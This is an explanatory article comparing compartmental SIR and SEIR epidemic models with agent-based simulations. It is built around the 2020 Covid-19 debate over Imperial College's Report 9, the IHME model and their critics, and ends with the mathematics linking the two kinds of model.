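# Should agent-based models of epidemics replace compartmental SIR models? The argument and the lessons of the 2020 Covid-19 debate

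## What are SIR models and agent-based models?

An epidemic model is a set of equations or a computer program that calculates how an infection spreads through a population. Epidemiologists use such models to estimate how many people will fall ill and when, and to compare measures such as vaccination or school closure before anyone tries them. Most are either compartmental or agent-based. A compartmental model tracks how many people are in each disease state and how fast they move between states. An agent-based model represents each person separately, with an age, a home, a set of contacts and rules for what happens when one of those contacts is infectious. Governments used both types in the Covid-19 pandemic, and the best known model was an agent-based simulation from Imperial College London.

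Compartmental models are much older than agent-based models. According to Brauer's *Mathematical epidemiology* (2017), public health physicians laid the foundations of compartmental modelling between 1900 and 1935. In 1906 W.H. Hamer proposed that the rate of new infections depends on how many people can still catch the disease and how many can pass it on. Ronald Ross, who had shown how mosquitoes transmit malaria, used a simple compartmental model to argue that malaria could be controlled by reducing the number of mosquitoes below a critical level, without killing them all. In 1927 W.O. Kermack and A.G. McKendrick published a general theory of epidemics. The SIR model, the simplest compartmental model in common use, is a special case of that theory.

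### The three equations

The SIR model sorts a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), who are immune. It leaves out births, deaths and migration. Three equations give the rate at which each number changes, here per day:

dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Beta (β) is the number of people one infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the population is susceptible, so one infected person causes βS/N new infections a day, and I infected people cause βSI/N. That term appears twice, with a minus sign where people leave the susceptible group and a plus sign where they join the infected group. Gamma (γ) is the share of infected people who recover each day. If γ is 0.2, an infection lasts 1/0.2 = 5 days on average.

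Suppose a town of a million has 1,000 infected people, with β = 0.48 and γ = 0.2. While almost everyone is susceptible, there are about 480 new infections and 200 recoveries a day, so the number of infected people grows by about 280 a day. Once only half the town is susceptible, the same 1,000 people would cause about 240 new infections a day, and the number infected would grow by only about 40 a day.

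The product S × I assumes homogeneous mixing, meaning that every person is equally likely to meet every other. Kollepara, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2021), in *Modeling complex systems*, list the model's other assumptions. Everyone is equally infectious and equally susceptible. An infected person's chance of recovering on a given day does not depend on how long they have been ill. Neither people's behaviour nor the virus changes. The number of people in each group is a continuous quantity and is not affected by chance, so infections can fall to a thousandth of a person without ever reaching zero.

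### R0, the herd immunity threshold and the final size

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed behaviour. In the SIR model one case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. The town above has R0 = 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. That is plausible for early Covid-19. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, pooled studies from before 26 February 2020 and estimated an R0 of 2.7, with a 95% credible interval from 1.6 to 3.9.

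The herd immunity threshold follows from the second equation, which one can rewrite as

dI/dt = γ I (R0 S/N − 1)

Infections fall when the bracket is negative, which happens when the susceptible share S/N drops below 1/R0 and the immune share rises above 1 − 1/R0. For R0 = 2.4, this threshold is 1 − 0.417 = 0.583, or about 58%. Vaccination planners use the same formula. As *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* sets out, if a share v of the population is immune before the disease arrives, each early case infects R0(1 − v) others, and an epidemic cannot take off when that product is below one.

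An epidemic that reaches 58% by infection does not stop there. In the SIR model with R0 = 2.4, about 22% of the population is infected at the moment of the peak, and although each of those people goes on to infect fewer than one other, together they infect a great many. To find where it ends, divide the first equation by the third. Time drops out, leaving

dS/dR = −R0 S/N

The solution is S = S(0) exp(−R0 R/N), where S(0) is the number susceptible at the start, practically the whole population. When the epidemic is over nobody is infected, so everyone is either recovered or still susceptible. Write z for the final size, the share infected by the end. The share who escaped is 1 − z, and so

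z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

*The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic* derives the same equation slightly differently. The equation also follows from an argument without calculus. Over the whole epidemic, zN people catch the disease, and each passes it on R0 times to people picked at random, some of whom have already had it. The average person therefore receives it R0 z times. In a large population, the chance of never receiving it is exp(−R0 z), which is the fraction of people who escape infection.

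Because z appears on both sides of the equation, we solve it by guessing a value and correcting it. With R0 = 2.4, a guess of z = 0.5 makes the right-hand side 0.70. Substituting 0.70 gives 0.81, then 0.86, then 0.87, and the values settle just under 0.88. In the SIR model, then, 88% of the population has been infected by the end of the epidemic, 30 percentage points more than the threshold. By then a new case would infect only 0.12 × 2.4, or about 0.3, other people. In *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) call this quantity the effective reproduction number at the end of the epidemic.

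The final size is very sensitive to some details but not to others. It does not depend on speed, because changing γ while holding R0 fixed only stretches or squeezes the time axis, as Kollepara and colleagues point out. It also does not depend on whether all cases infect similar numbers of people or a few superspreaders cause most of the transmission, provided the average stays at R0. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) proves this for a population in which everyone is equally susceptible and each transmission reaches a random member. Real populations meet neither condition, and heterogeneity, meaning differences between people in susceptibility, infectiousness or number of contacts, can change both the 58% and the 88%.

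### More compartments

Few of the compartmental models that advised governments on Covid-19 were this bare. Modellers usually begin by adding an exposed state for people who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on, which turns SIR into SEIR:

dS/dt = −β S I / N

dE/dt = β S I / N − σ E

dI/dt = σ E − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

Here σ (sigma) is the share of exposed people who become infectious each day, so 1/σ is the average wait.

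Researchers disagree about how much the exposed state adds. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Compartmental structures used in modeling COVID-19*, reviewed 241 papers and took SEIR as the proper starting point because Covid-19 has a distinct incubation period. Kollepara and colleagues see less need for it. They took an SEIR model with β = 0.25, σ = 0.167 and a recovery rate of 0.125, and produced a nearly identical epidemic from an SIR model with β = 0.119 and γ = 0.059. Growth rate, R0, threshold and final size all agreed. However, γ in this SIR model no longer describes how long people are ill. It is chosen to fit the curve, so modellers who use a measured infectious period instead will get the wrong curve. Their argument seems right for the broad course of an epidemic. A hospital planner has better reason to want the extra states, because they need to know how many days separate a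 rise in infections from a rise in admissions.

Davies and colleagues, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, divided infected people into several compartments in their model of the UK. An exposed person becomes infectious after four days on average and then follows one of two paths. Some people are infectious for 1.5 days before symptoms begin and 3.5 days afterwards. The rest have few or no symptoms and are infectious for five days, but only half as infectious as the first group. Older people are more likely to follow the first path.

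Age matters for contacts too, and this is where compartmental models part company with homogeneous mixing. The modeller gives each age group its own S, E, I and R, and connects the groups with a contact matrix, a table whose cells hold the average number of daily contacts that a person in one age group has with people in another. For a susceptible person in age group a, the daily rate of infection becomes

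p × [C(a,1) × I(1)/N(1) + C(a,2) × I(2)/N(2) + …]

where p is the chance of transmission per contact, C(a,b) is the matrix cell for contacts of group a with group b, and I(b)/N(b) is the infected share of group b. Suppose a child meets eight children and three adults a day, with 1% of children and 0.2% of adults infected. That makes 0.08 + 0.006 = 0.086 infectious contacts a day, nearly all of them with other children. If one such contact in twenty transmits, the child's risk is about 0.4% a day.

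Modellers used to guess at these tables, but in the 1990s John Edmunds and colleagues began asking people about their contacts. Their pilot study defined a contact as a two-way conversation, within normal speaking distance, in which each party spoke at least two words, according to Mossong (2026) in *On the evolution of the company we keep*. POLYMOD, a European project published in 2008, collected contact diaries from 7,290 people in eight countries. *Incorporating social contact data in spatio-temporal models for infectious disease spread* notes that the participants, especially schoolchildren and young adults, mostly met people of their own age. Models that use such diaries assume that conversations are a fair stand-in for chances to infect. The tables also go out of date. Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026), in *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19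 pandemic*, found that people in the UK reported 9.1 contacts a day between November 2024 and March 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2006 but 40% more than in late 2022.

Modellers can also represent a policy by changing the contact matrix. Davies and colleagues kept separate matrices for home, work, school and other contacts. They modelled school closures by setting the school matrix to zero, shielding of people over 70 by cutting that group's work and other contacts to a quarter, and a lockdown by removing 90% of all contacts outside the home.

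Modellers can add geography in a similar way. A metapopulation model gives each city or region its own compartments, and travel moves people or infections between them. Kong and colleagues reviewed one model that linked SEIR populations around the world by airline routes to study travel restrictions, and another that covered ten large US cities using data on people's movements. Davies and colleagues divided the UK into 186 county-level units, and in their model the virus arrived in London boroughs in the first week and elsewhere over the first four weeks.

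Every compartmental model treats the people within a compartment as interchangeable. If the compartments are divided by age and county, two infected 42-year-olds in the same county are identical in the model, whatever their households or jobs. The modeller can split the compartments again to tell them apart, but every split multiplies the number of compartments. Only the simplest compartmental models assume homogeneous mixing, in which everybody meets everybody. Compartmental models can also include chance, and Davies and colleagues ran a random version of theirs 200 times for each policy.

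### One day in an agent-based simulation

Agent-based models instead start with the individual. One example is Covasim, a widely used Covid-19 simulator from the Institute for Disease Modeling in Seattle. Kerr, Stuart and colleagues describe its workings in detail in *Covasim* (2021).

Before simulating the first day, the program needs a synthetic population, an invented set of people whose statistics resemble those of a real place. In the most detailed version, the program draws household sizes from census or survey data, picks a reference person for each household, such as its head, and gives that person an age. It then gives the other members ages that typically occur in the same household. It assigns children to schools in an order that tends to keep neighbours together, and employed adults to workplaces of realistic size. Because pupils in a large school have close contact with only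 some of the others, each pupil gets a random set of contacts there, about 20 on average. Workers get contacts at their workplaces in the same way. Everyone also has about 20 random contacts in the wider community. The result is a network in which each link joins two particular people.

A simulated day then runs roughly as follows.

First the program updates everyone's health. An agent who caught the virus becomes infectious after an average of about four and a half days, and any symptoms follow about a day later. The program draws the exact wait before infectiousness at random for each person. The chance of symptoms depends on age, and is 50% for a child under ten and 90% for someone over 80. The program makes further random draws to determine whether the illness becomes severe, then critical, then fatal. If there are more critical patients than intensive care beds, those without a bed have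 twice the usual risk of dying.

Next the program adds any infections that people bring in from outside and applies the policy rules. A school closure deletes the lines in the school network, while masks keep the lines but lower the chance of transmission along each. The two policies can produce almost the same epidemic curve, but they differ once contact tracing begins, because tracers don't have to trace deleted contacts. Testing finds some infected agents after a delay. By default, isolation then cuts an agent's transmission by 70% at home and 90% elsewhere. Tracers can also look up that agent's contacts and quarantine them.

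The program then goes through each infectious agent's contacts and calculates the probability that each susceptible one catches the virus. The starting value is 0.050 per day for a household contact, 0.010 at school or work and 0.005 in the community. Suppose an infectious father lives with his seven-year-old daughter. Children under ten have a relative susceptibility of 0.34, so if his viral load is average, her risk that day is 0.050 × 0.34 = 0.017. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.017, she is infected. Otherwise, the program draws again the next day. Viral load varies widely between agents and is highest early in the infection, which is how the model produces superspreaders.

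Last, the program counts the day's infections, tests, admissions and deaths, and moves on to the next day.

Each run of such a model produces one possible course of the epidemic. The teaching page *Modelling infectious diseases* shows how much these can vary, using 100 identical runs with 1,000 agents, one initial case and R0 = 2. The first case sometimes infected nobody, while the largest epidemic reached 856 people. Modellers therefore repeat the simulation many times with different random numbers and report a range. Kerr and colleagues use the middle 80% of runs. For large populations, they also save computing time by letting one agent stand for several people, so an agent does not always represent one person.

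Agent-based and compartmental models mostly represent the disease in the same way, but differ in how they represent who meets whom. A Covasim agent is susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered or dead, with the infectious state divided by severity. Kong and colleagues found that the agent-based models in their review generally had simpler disease states than the elaborate compartmental ones, using a plain SEIR scheme or something close to it, because the modellers had put the complexity into the people and their contacts. *Agent-based models*, a user guide from the Institute for Disease Modeling, notes that a simple agent-based model can mimic a compartmental one if the agents are largely alike and move from susceptible to infected to recovered.

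### Forecasts, scenarios and fitting to data

Either kind of model can produce forecasts and scenario projections, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A forecast says what will happen and can be checked against later data. *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* describes an age-structured compartmental model that used data on hospital cases and deaths from ten regions to make short-term predictions for each, which anyone could compare with the real counts within weeks. A scenario projection says what would happen under stated conditions. Davies and colleagues projected 350,000 UK deaths by December 2021, with a 95% range of 170,000 to 480,000, if nobody took any measures against the virus. The country did take measures, so the actual number of deaths cannot show whether the projection was right.

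Calibrating a model means choosing parameter values so that its output matches observations, and validating it means testing it on data that were not used to build or calibrate it. Kerr and colleagues did both with Covasim for King County, which includes Seattle. They calibrated the model to the county's records from 27 January to 14 November 2020, and it reproduced three waves of infection. To validate it, they ran it on to the end of December, assuming that restrictions due on 16 November would cut transmission by 15%. Cases had been climbing fast, but the model correctly projected that they would level off. It underestimated deaths, though the real figures stayed inside its 80% range. This test was possible only because the restrictions came into force. The same paper estimates that without them daily infections would have been about three times as high by the end of the year, which no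 later data can test directly.

A close fit during calibration is weaker evidence than it looks, as the founding paper of the field shows. Kermack and McKendrick compared their theory with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* calls the rise and fall of these deaths the first epidemic curve. Kermack and McKendrick took the match as support for the idea that an epidemic declines because it runs short of susceptible people. But following later work by Nicolas Bacaër, *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* explains that the deaths came from a disease of rats and mice that spilled over into humans. The plague had been rising and falling with the seasons since at least 1897, and it came back year after year until at least 1911.

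## What did people argue about in 2020?

Most of the arguments about epidemic models in 2020 go back to an Imperial College London paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), by Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues. It came out on 16 March, and almost everyone calls it Report 9. The team simulated the epidemic person by person in Great Britain and the United States, with no intervention and under several policies, and concluded that both countries would have to give up much of their social life for months. Some critics thought the simulation was too crude, others thought it was too pessimistic, and many confused its scenarios.

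### Report 9

Neil Ferguson wrote the simulation in the mid-2000s to plan for pandemic influenza. *Commentary on Ferguson, et al., "Impact of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions..."* (Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues, 2020) describes its origins. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government began funding models of outbreaks, and in 2004 it set up a research network called MIDAS. Three MIDAS groups, including Imperial's, studied whether health services could contain a new flu strain in Southeast Asia, and whether several weak measures together could slow it in the United States until a vaccine arrived. Sceptics at the time doubted that people would tolerate aggressive social distancing. In March 2020 there was no vaccine or effective antiviral, so distancing was the only part of the old plan that still applied.

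The program, later released as CovidSim, builds households, schools and workplaces from census and other data, much as Covasim does. It also places people on a map using real population density and commuting distances, and those who live close together are more likely to meet in the wider community. About a third of transmission happens in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere.

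For Covid-19 the team replaced the flu's characteristics with early estimates, many of them from China. They set R0 at 2.4 and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They assumed an infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, of 0.9% in Great Britain, with a 95% credible interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. The rate rises with age, from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people over 80. They also assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed and that 30% of those would need critical care.

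They then compared five measures, each with assumptions about compliance. Under case isolation, 70% of people with symptoms stay at home for a week and cut their outside contacts by three quarters. Under household quarantine, half of the affected households stay in for two weeks, and contacts inside the home double. The other three measures were distancing for people over 70, distancing for everybody, and closing all schools and most universities.

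The team called a policy mitigation if it slowed the epidemic without stopping its growth, and suppression if it pushed the number of people each case infects below one. In the suppression scenarios below, case isolation and household quarantine, where used, stay on throughout. Distancing and school closure switch on when weekly intensive care cases pass a threshold, and switch off when cases fall to a quarter of that threshold. Great Britain had about 5,000 intensive care beds, including those hospitals could add in an emergency.

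| Scenario for Great Britain, R0 = 2.4 | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation for three months: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | two thirds lower |
| Suppression over two years: case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for all | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
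| Suppression over two years: the same, plus school closure | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

For the United States, Ferguson and colleagues put deaths at 2.2 million without measures and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation.

The figures of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths were projections for a scenario with no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely" and which never happened. Critics later treated the figures as failed forecasts. The team's wording made this misreading easier, because a few lines after calling the scenario unlikely, they "predict" the 510,000 deaths. The scenarios with measures received much less scrutiny, and they look too optimistic. The UK's official death count passed 100,000 in January 2021, less than halfway through the two years simulated. This is an imperfect test, however, because the government never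 followed the on-off rule in the simulation.

The case for suppression rested more on hospital beds than on total deaths. In the model, even the best mitigation policy would have required at least eight times the available beds. Ferguson and colleagues reached this conclusion only in the last few days before publication, after data from Italy and the UK led them to double their estimate of demand for intensive care. Even if the model had overestimated demand several-fold, mitigation would still have overwhelmed the hospitals. The team was much less sure about suppression, writing that nobody had tried anything so disruptive for so long and that it might not succeed in the long term.

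### How much did the individual detail add?

Without measures, the number of deaths is the population times the share infected times the fatality rate. Great Britain had about 65 million people. With the 81% infected that Report 9 gives for R0 = 2.4, the result is

65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

The plain SIR model has a final size of about 88% for the same R0, which gives

65,000,000 × 0.88 × 0.009 ≈ 515,000

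Three inputs and one equation give a result within about 1% of the 510,000 that a simulation with 940 parameters produced. The first product is a little low, partly because the fatality rate is rounded. A rate of 0.949% would also appear as 0.9%, and would raise the product to 500,000.

For the United States, with 330 million people, the multiplication gives 2.4 million and 2.6 million deaths, compared with 2.2 million in the report. Both results are too high, mainly because the 0.9% fatality rate is for Britain's age structure, and Americans were younger on average.

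The near-perfect match for Britain is partly luck, because the two models differ more at other values of R0. Between R0 = 2.0 and R0 = 2.6, deaths rise from 410,000 to 550,000 in Report 9, but only from about 466,000 to about 529,000 in the SIR calculation. Modelling individuals therefore changes the answer, but by no more than 14% in that range. The fatality rate matters far more. Across its credible interval, with 81% infected, deaths range from about 210,000 to 740,000.

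Why did the simulation infect 81% of people when the SIR model infects 88%? Superspreading alone would not explain it. The likelier reason is that people in the simulation keep meeting the same household members, classmates and neighbours, many of whom have already had the virus. An SIR modeller could get the same share by lowering R0 to 2.05, and nobody in March 2020 knew R0 well enough to rule that out. (Whether differences between people would have stopped the epidemic much earlier, as some argued on internet forums, is a separate question.)

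Eubank and colleagues, who build agent-based models at the University of Virginia, took much the same view at the time. They thought that Report 9 made reasonable assumptions but simplified social contact, and that a simple compartmental model would reach similar general conclusions.

The detail was more useful for comparing measures. In the simulation, case isolation alone cut peak demand for intensive care by 33%, and adding household quarantine raised the cut to 53%. The plain SIR model doesn't represent households. A modeller could lower β to represent the quarantine, but would need another source for the size of the reduction.

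### The case for agents

By 2020, the argument that epidemiology should move from equations to agents was more than a decade old. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, had made it in Nature during the swine flu pandemic, in *Modelling to Contain Pandemics* (Epstein, 2009). He credited the classical models with explaining herd immunity and why epidemics have a threshold. But he objected that they assume perfect mixing, treat everyone in a compartment as identical, and let nobody change their behaviour as the disease spreads. With simulated individuals, a modeller can trace exactly who infected whom. Above all, Epstein wrote, agents can be made to behave "something like real people", with their errors, biases and fears.

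The complaint about perfect mixing applies more to the plain SIR model than to the compartmental models used to advise governments in 2020. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* (2020) makes a milder complaint, that compartmental models become cumbersome as modellers add differences between people.

Epstein's point about behaviour is more serious, but it counts against Report 9 as well. The agents in Report 9 had homes and jobs, but fear did not change their behaviour. Fixed shares of them complied with each measure, and without a measure they carried on as normal as deaths rose. Simulating individuals makes it possible to give them realistic reactions, but modellers still have to work out what those reactions are.

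That work has gone slowly. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, from November 2025, reports that the great majority of epidemic models with changing behaviour are still compartmental, usually with a simple feedback loop added to the equations, and that only a handful use agents. In one of these, by Epstein and colleagues, 1,800 agents on a grid spread both disease and fear, and frightened agents could flee or isolate. The equation-based version of their model produced repeated waves of infection, but Epstein and colleagues did not show that the agent-based version did too.

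Squazzoni, Polhill and colleagues renewed the argument on 31 March 2020 in *Computational Models That Matter During a Global Pandemic Outbreak*. The eleven authors came from social simulation, a field that uses agent-based models to study societies. They agreed with Epstein that equations leave out how people respond to policies. Their example was a lockdown meant to protect the elderly, which may work differently where several generations share a home than where old people live alone but often see their neighbours.

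Much of the paper by Squazzoni and colleagues criticises existing agent-based models, including Imperial's, one that simulated 24 million Australians and one for India, so it should not be read as a plea to replace equations with agents. They found all of these models weak in their calibration, their theory of behaviour, or both. None had an explicit account, from data or theory, of how individuals behave. They also objected that nobody outside Imperial had seen the code for its model, and called on modellers to publish their programs and on public agencies to share their data.

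Imperial's critics got some of the openness they wanted when Imperial released a rewritten version of its code that spring, though software engineers promptly attacked the code's quality. The critics acknowledged that their proposal for modelling behaviour with detailed agents needed detailed data, which did not exist in March 2020. Their example of grandparents who live with schoolchildren is also less damaging to Imperial than it looks, because Imperial's model, CovidSim, takes household composition from the census and so can represent such households. But it had no comparable data on who would obey a lockdown, or for how long.

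### What Imperial left out

The best known criticism of Report 9 came one day after it, from Shen, Taleb and Bar-Yam (2020), who study complex systems and extreme risks. *Review of Ferguson et al "Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions..."* agreed with the report's central conclusion that suppression was essential, but found it too pessimistic about what would follow. The three researchers believed a few weeks of lockdown, combined with contact tracing and door-to-door checks for symptoms, could end the outbreak completely, as seemed to be happening in China. Report 9's scenarios included neither tracing nor mass testing, so infections rose again whenever the measures ended.

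They were right about the omission. Ferguson and colleagues discussed South Korean-style testing and tracing only as something that might become feasible once cases had fallen. Eubank and colleagues defended this on the grounds that a shortage of tests had made early detection and tracing impossible. That was fair for March, but it does not explain why Ferguson's team left tracing out of a simulation that covered two years. A reader's letter in the BMJ, *The paper does not acknowledge the limitations of the Imperial model*, later repeated the objection and cited South Korea, Taiwan and New Zealand as places that had succeeded by tracing without a lockdown, although New Zealand had in fact locked down.

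Shen and colleagues also stated flatly that the report's conclusions about resurgence were wrong. Those conclusions proved right in Britain, where infections were rising exponentially again by October 2020. Shen and colleagues could answer that Britain never built the tracing system they had in mind, but then their claim was also a scenario projection, which depended on that system being built.

Shen and colleagues' description of the model in Report 9 was less reliable. The first version of their review wrongly classed it with SIR differential equation models. Four days later they corrected this and called the model agent-based, but wrote that it did not include "spatial inhomogeneity". Report 9, however, describes people placed on a map by population density, contacts that depend on distance, and separate epidemics in different US states.

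The review's criticism about superspreading is partly right. Its first version said that the model left out the "fat tail" of contagion, the rare people who infect very many others. But Report 9 draws each person's infectiousness from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 0.25, so the most infectious fifth of people account for about four fifths of the total. The second version therefore made a narrower point, that a gamma distribution falls off too quickly to allow for the most extreme events. This matters particularly for bans on mass gatherings, which Report 9 expected to have little benefit because people spend little of their time at them. If dozens of people can catch the virus at a single choir practice or church service, time spent there is a poor guide to how much a ban would help.

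None of these objections is a reason to prefer compartmental models to agent-based ones. Contact tracing fits naturally into an agent-based model, and Covasim included it in 2020. Shen and colleagues wanted less reliance on simulation more than they wanted a different simulation. They thought it more useful to advise governments to "go all out" and improve their methods along the way.

### The re-run and the schools

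In October 2020, physicists at the University of Edinburgh published an independent re-run of the Imperial model, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020). They ran the released CovidSim code with about 70 million simulated people, averaged ten runs for each scenario, and got essentially the same results as Report 9. They thought its main conclusions "not especially surprising". If a disease kills about 1% of those it infects and nearly everyone is susceptible, an epidemic in a country of 70 million will kill hundreds of thousands.

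Rice and colleagues also compared the simulation with events since March. An R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 matched British deaths better than 2.4 did. Without control measures, the higher R0 would have changed total deaths little, since most people are infected even at 2.4, but the epidemic would have spread much faster. They thought that cases might have been doubling every three days in early March, whereas Report 9 started its simulated epidemic with a doubling time of five days. They concluded that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with the right R0. But they chose that R0 after seeing the deaths, which is calibration rather than validation, and they conceded that changing other parameters could have produced the same fit.

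The finding that closing schools could increase the number of deaths made the news, but it was already in one of Report 9's tables, where hardly anyone had noticed it. In that table, case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s together cut deaths by 49%. With schools and universities closed as well, deaths fell by only 29 to 32%. Closing them therefore raised deaths from about 260,000 to as many as 360,000.

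The reason is timing. In these mitigation scenarios, most measures last three months and distancing for the over-70s lasts four. With schools open, the virus spreads quickly among younger people, few of whom die, while older people keep their distance. By the time the over-70s stop distancing, many of the people around them are immune and the epidemic is nearly over. With schools closed, far fewer young people catch the virus during the measures. When schools reopen, a second wave starts among the young, and it is still going when the over-70s stop distancing. A third peak follows among the elderly, and it is the deadliest. Rice and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that children kept at home infect their grandparents, but raising transmission within households to an extreme level made very little difference.

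Other epidemiologists accepted the calculation but objected to how people might use it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick pointed out that every scenario lifted all the measures after about three months and then let the second wave run unchecked. Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh called this "probably unrealistic", since governments were already bringing restrictions back. Rice and colleagues also left out vaccines, which the UK began giving in December 2020. Leaving them out can make a policy that only postpones infections look futile, even though it could save many lives if a vaccine were nine months away.

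Later work gives the finding limited support. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a 2025 modelling study of 74 countries, used the actual dates of closures from 2020 to 2022 and compared the results with a simulation in which schools stayed open. Its median estimate for the UK was that closures increased deaths by 7%. It estimated that closures reduced deaths by 73% in Thailand and eased peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries. The effect that Rice and colleagues described can therefore perhaps occur under real policies, but the 7% increase is much smaller than the increase of nearly 40% in the three-month scenario. The 7% is also a model's estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the UK if schools had stayed open.

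After re-running the model, Rice and colleagues noted that, contrary to popular belief, Report 9 never specifically modelled the lockdown that Britain imposed. Even its strictest package of measures did not stop people from going to work. Keeling objected to another popular belief, that Imperial's model alone had caused the lockdown. Several groups had been analysing the growing epidemic and advising the government, and he thought singling out one of them undervalued the consensus they had reached.

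### The model that was neither

In the United States, the model that drew the most criticism that spring came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. White House officials cited it at press briefings. The early IHME model fitted a curve to death counts. It did not represent susceptible people, infected people or transmission, so it was neither compartmental nor agent-based, though people often discussed it and Imperial's model as rival versions of the same thing.

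The IHME team assumed that cumulative deaths per head in each place follow an S-shaped curve,

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

where erf is the error function, familiar from the normal distribution in statistics. Here p is the final level of deaths, β the day on which deaths peak, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. The team estimated these numbers from places further along in their epidemics, above all Wuhan, and adjusted them for how soon each US state had introduced distancing. They had a reason for avoiding SIR models, which they thought would overstate the need for hospital beds by ignoring changes in behaviour and policy. Wuhan had brought its outbreak under control with well under 1% of its people confirmed as infected.

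The trouble with fitting cumulative deaths to this formula is that daily deaths must then follow a symmetrical bell curve, falling as quickly as they rose and then staying near zero. In late March, the model projected 81,114 US deaths over four months, with a range from 38,242 to 162,106, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. It also projected that deaths would fall below ten a day by the first week of June, but hundreds of Americans were still dying every day that week.

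Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had warned of this in mid-April in *Caution Warranted*. They described the IHME model as a statistical one with "no epidemiologic basis". They doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere, or that American states could follow the same course as Hubei, the province around Wuhan, where the restrictions were much harsher. A single bell curve also could not produce a second wave when restrictions ended. The projections were unstable too, with expected deaths in New York rising from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days.

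*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's forecasts against the deaths that states reported. A 95% interval should miss the actual number about one time in twenty. On 30 March, deaths in 73% of states fell outside the interval issued the day before, and on 1 April the figure was 76%. During April the intervals contained far more of the outcomes, but mainly because the team had made them much wider. The central estimates did not improve. A major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, and deaths in more than half the states fell outside them. In New York, according to *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020), IHME's predictions of intensive care use began to match reality only in early May, when the wave was already receding.

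*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends the IHME model, arguing that critics mistook a conditional projection for a forecast, much as they did with Report 9. The model assumed that every state would soon adopt strict distancing and keep it up, so its low death toll applied only if they did. This is a reasonable defence of the four-month total, but not of the next-day forecasts, since no state could have changed the following day's deaths by relaxing its rules overnight.

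## When do the two kinds of model give the same answer?

An agent-based model with homogeneous mixing follows the SIR equations closely once the population is large and enough people are infected. The two models differ when whether an epidemic starts depends on a handful of cases, and when people keep meeting the same contacts.

### The large-population limit

In an agent-based model of n agents who mix homogeneously, each infected agent infects each susceptible agent at a rate of β/n a day and recovers at a rate of γ a day. With S susceptible and I infected agents, there are S × I pairs in which one agent could infect the other, so the simulation produces βSI/n new infections a day on average, which is the infection term of the SIR model. But S and I vary from run to run, and the SIR equations use the product of their averages, which generally differs from the average of their product.

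Beck and Armbruster (2015) show in *Elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field model for the SIR process* that the error shrinks to zero as n grows. The error is at most half the combined variance of the susceptible and infected shares, and chance adds to that variance only through terms divided by n. Over any fixed period, the runs therefore cluster more tightly around the SIR curve as n grows. Thomas Kurtz first proved this in 1970 with more advanced mathematics. Chance averages out in large populations, as it does over many coin tosses. If ten people are infected and each has a 20% chance of recovering today, two will recover on average, but none or five would not be very surprising. If 100,000 are infected, the number who recover will almost always be within 400 of 20,000.

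The proof requires the infected share at the start to approach a fixed value as the population grows. If that value is a thousandth, 1,000 people start infected in a population of a million, and 10,000 in ten million. When an epidemic begins with one traveller, the starting share tends to zero, and in that limit the equations predict no epidemic. For any real population, the SIR equations turn one case into a full epidemic whenever R0 is above one, but in a simulation that person may recover before infecting anybody.

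According to *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018), if an epidemic starts from a single case, the share of people infected by the end tends either to zero or to the deterministic model's final size as the population grows. For R0 = 2.4, that final size is 88%.

### The chance that an outbreak dies out

Nobody needs a full simulation to work out how likely each branch is. In the early days, as Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, explains, infected people hardly ever try to infect the same person twice, so each case infects others independently. The outbreak then grows like a family tree, which mathematicians call a branching process. Let q be the probability that the tree started by one case dies out. If that case infects m people, all m of their trees must die out too, which has probability q^m. Averaging over the possible values of m gives

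q = p(0) + p(1) q + p(2) q² + p(3) q³ + …

where p(m) is the chance of infecting exactly m people. The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer.

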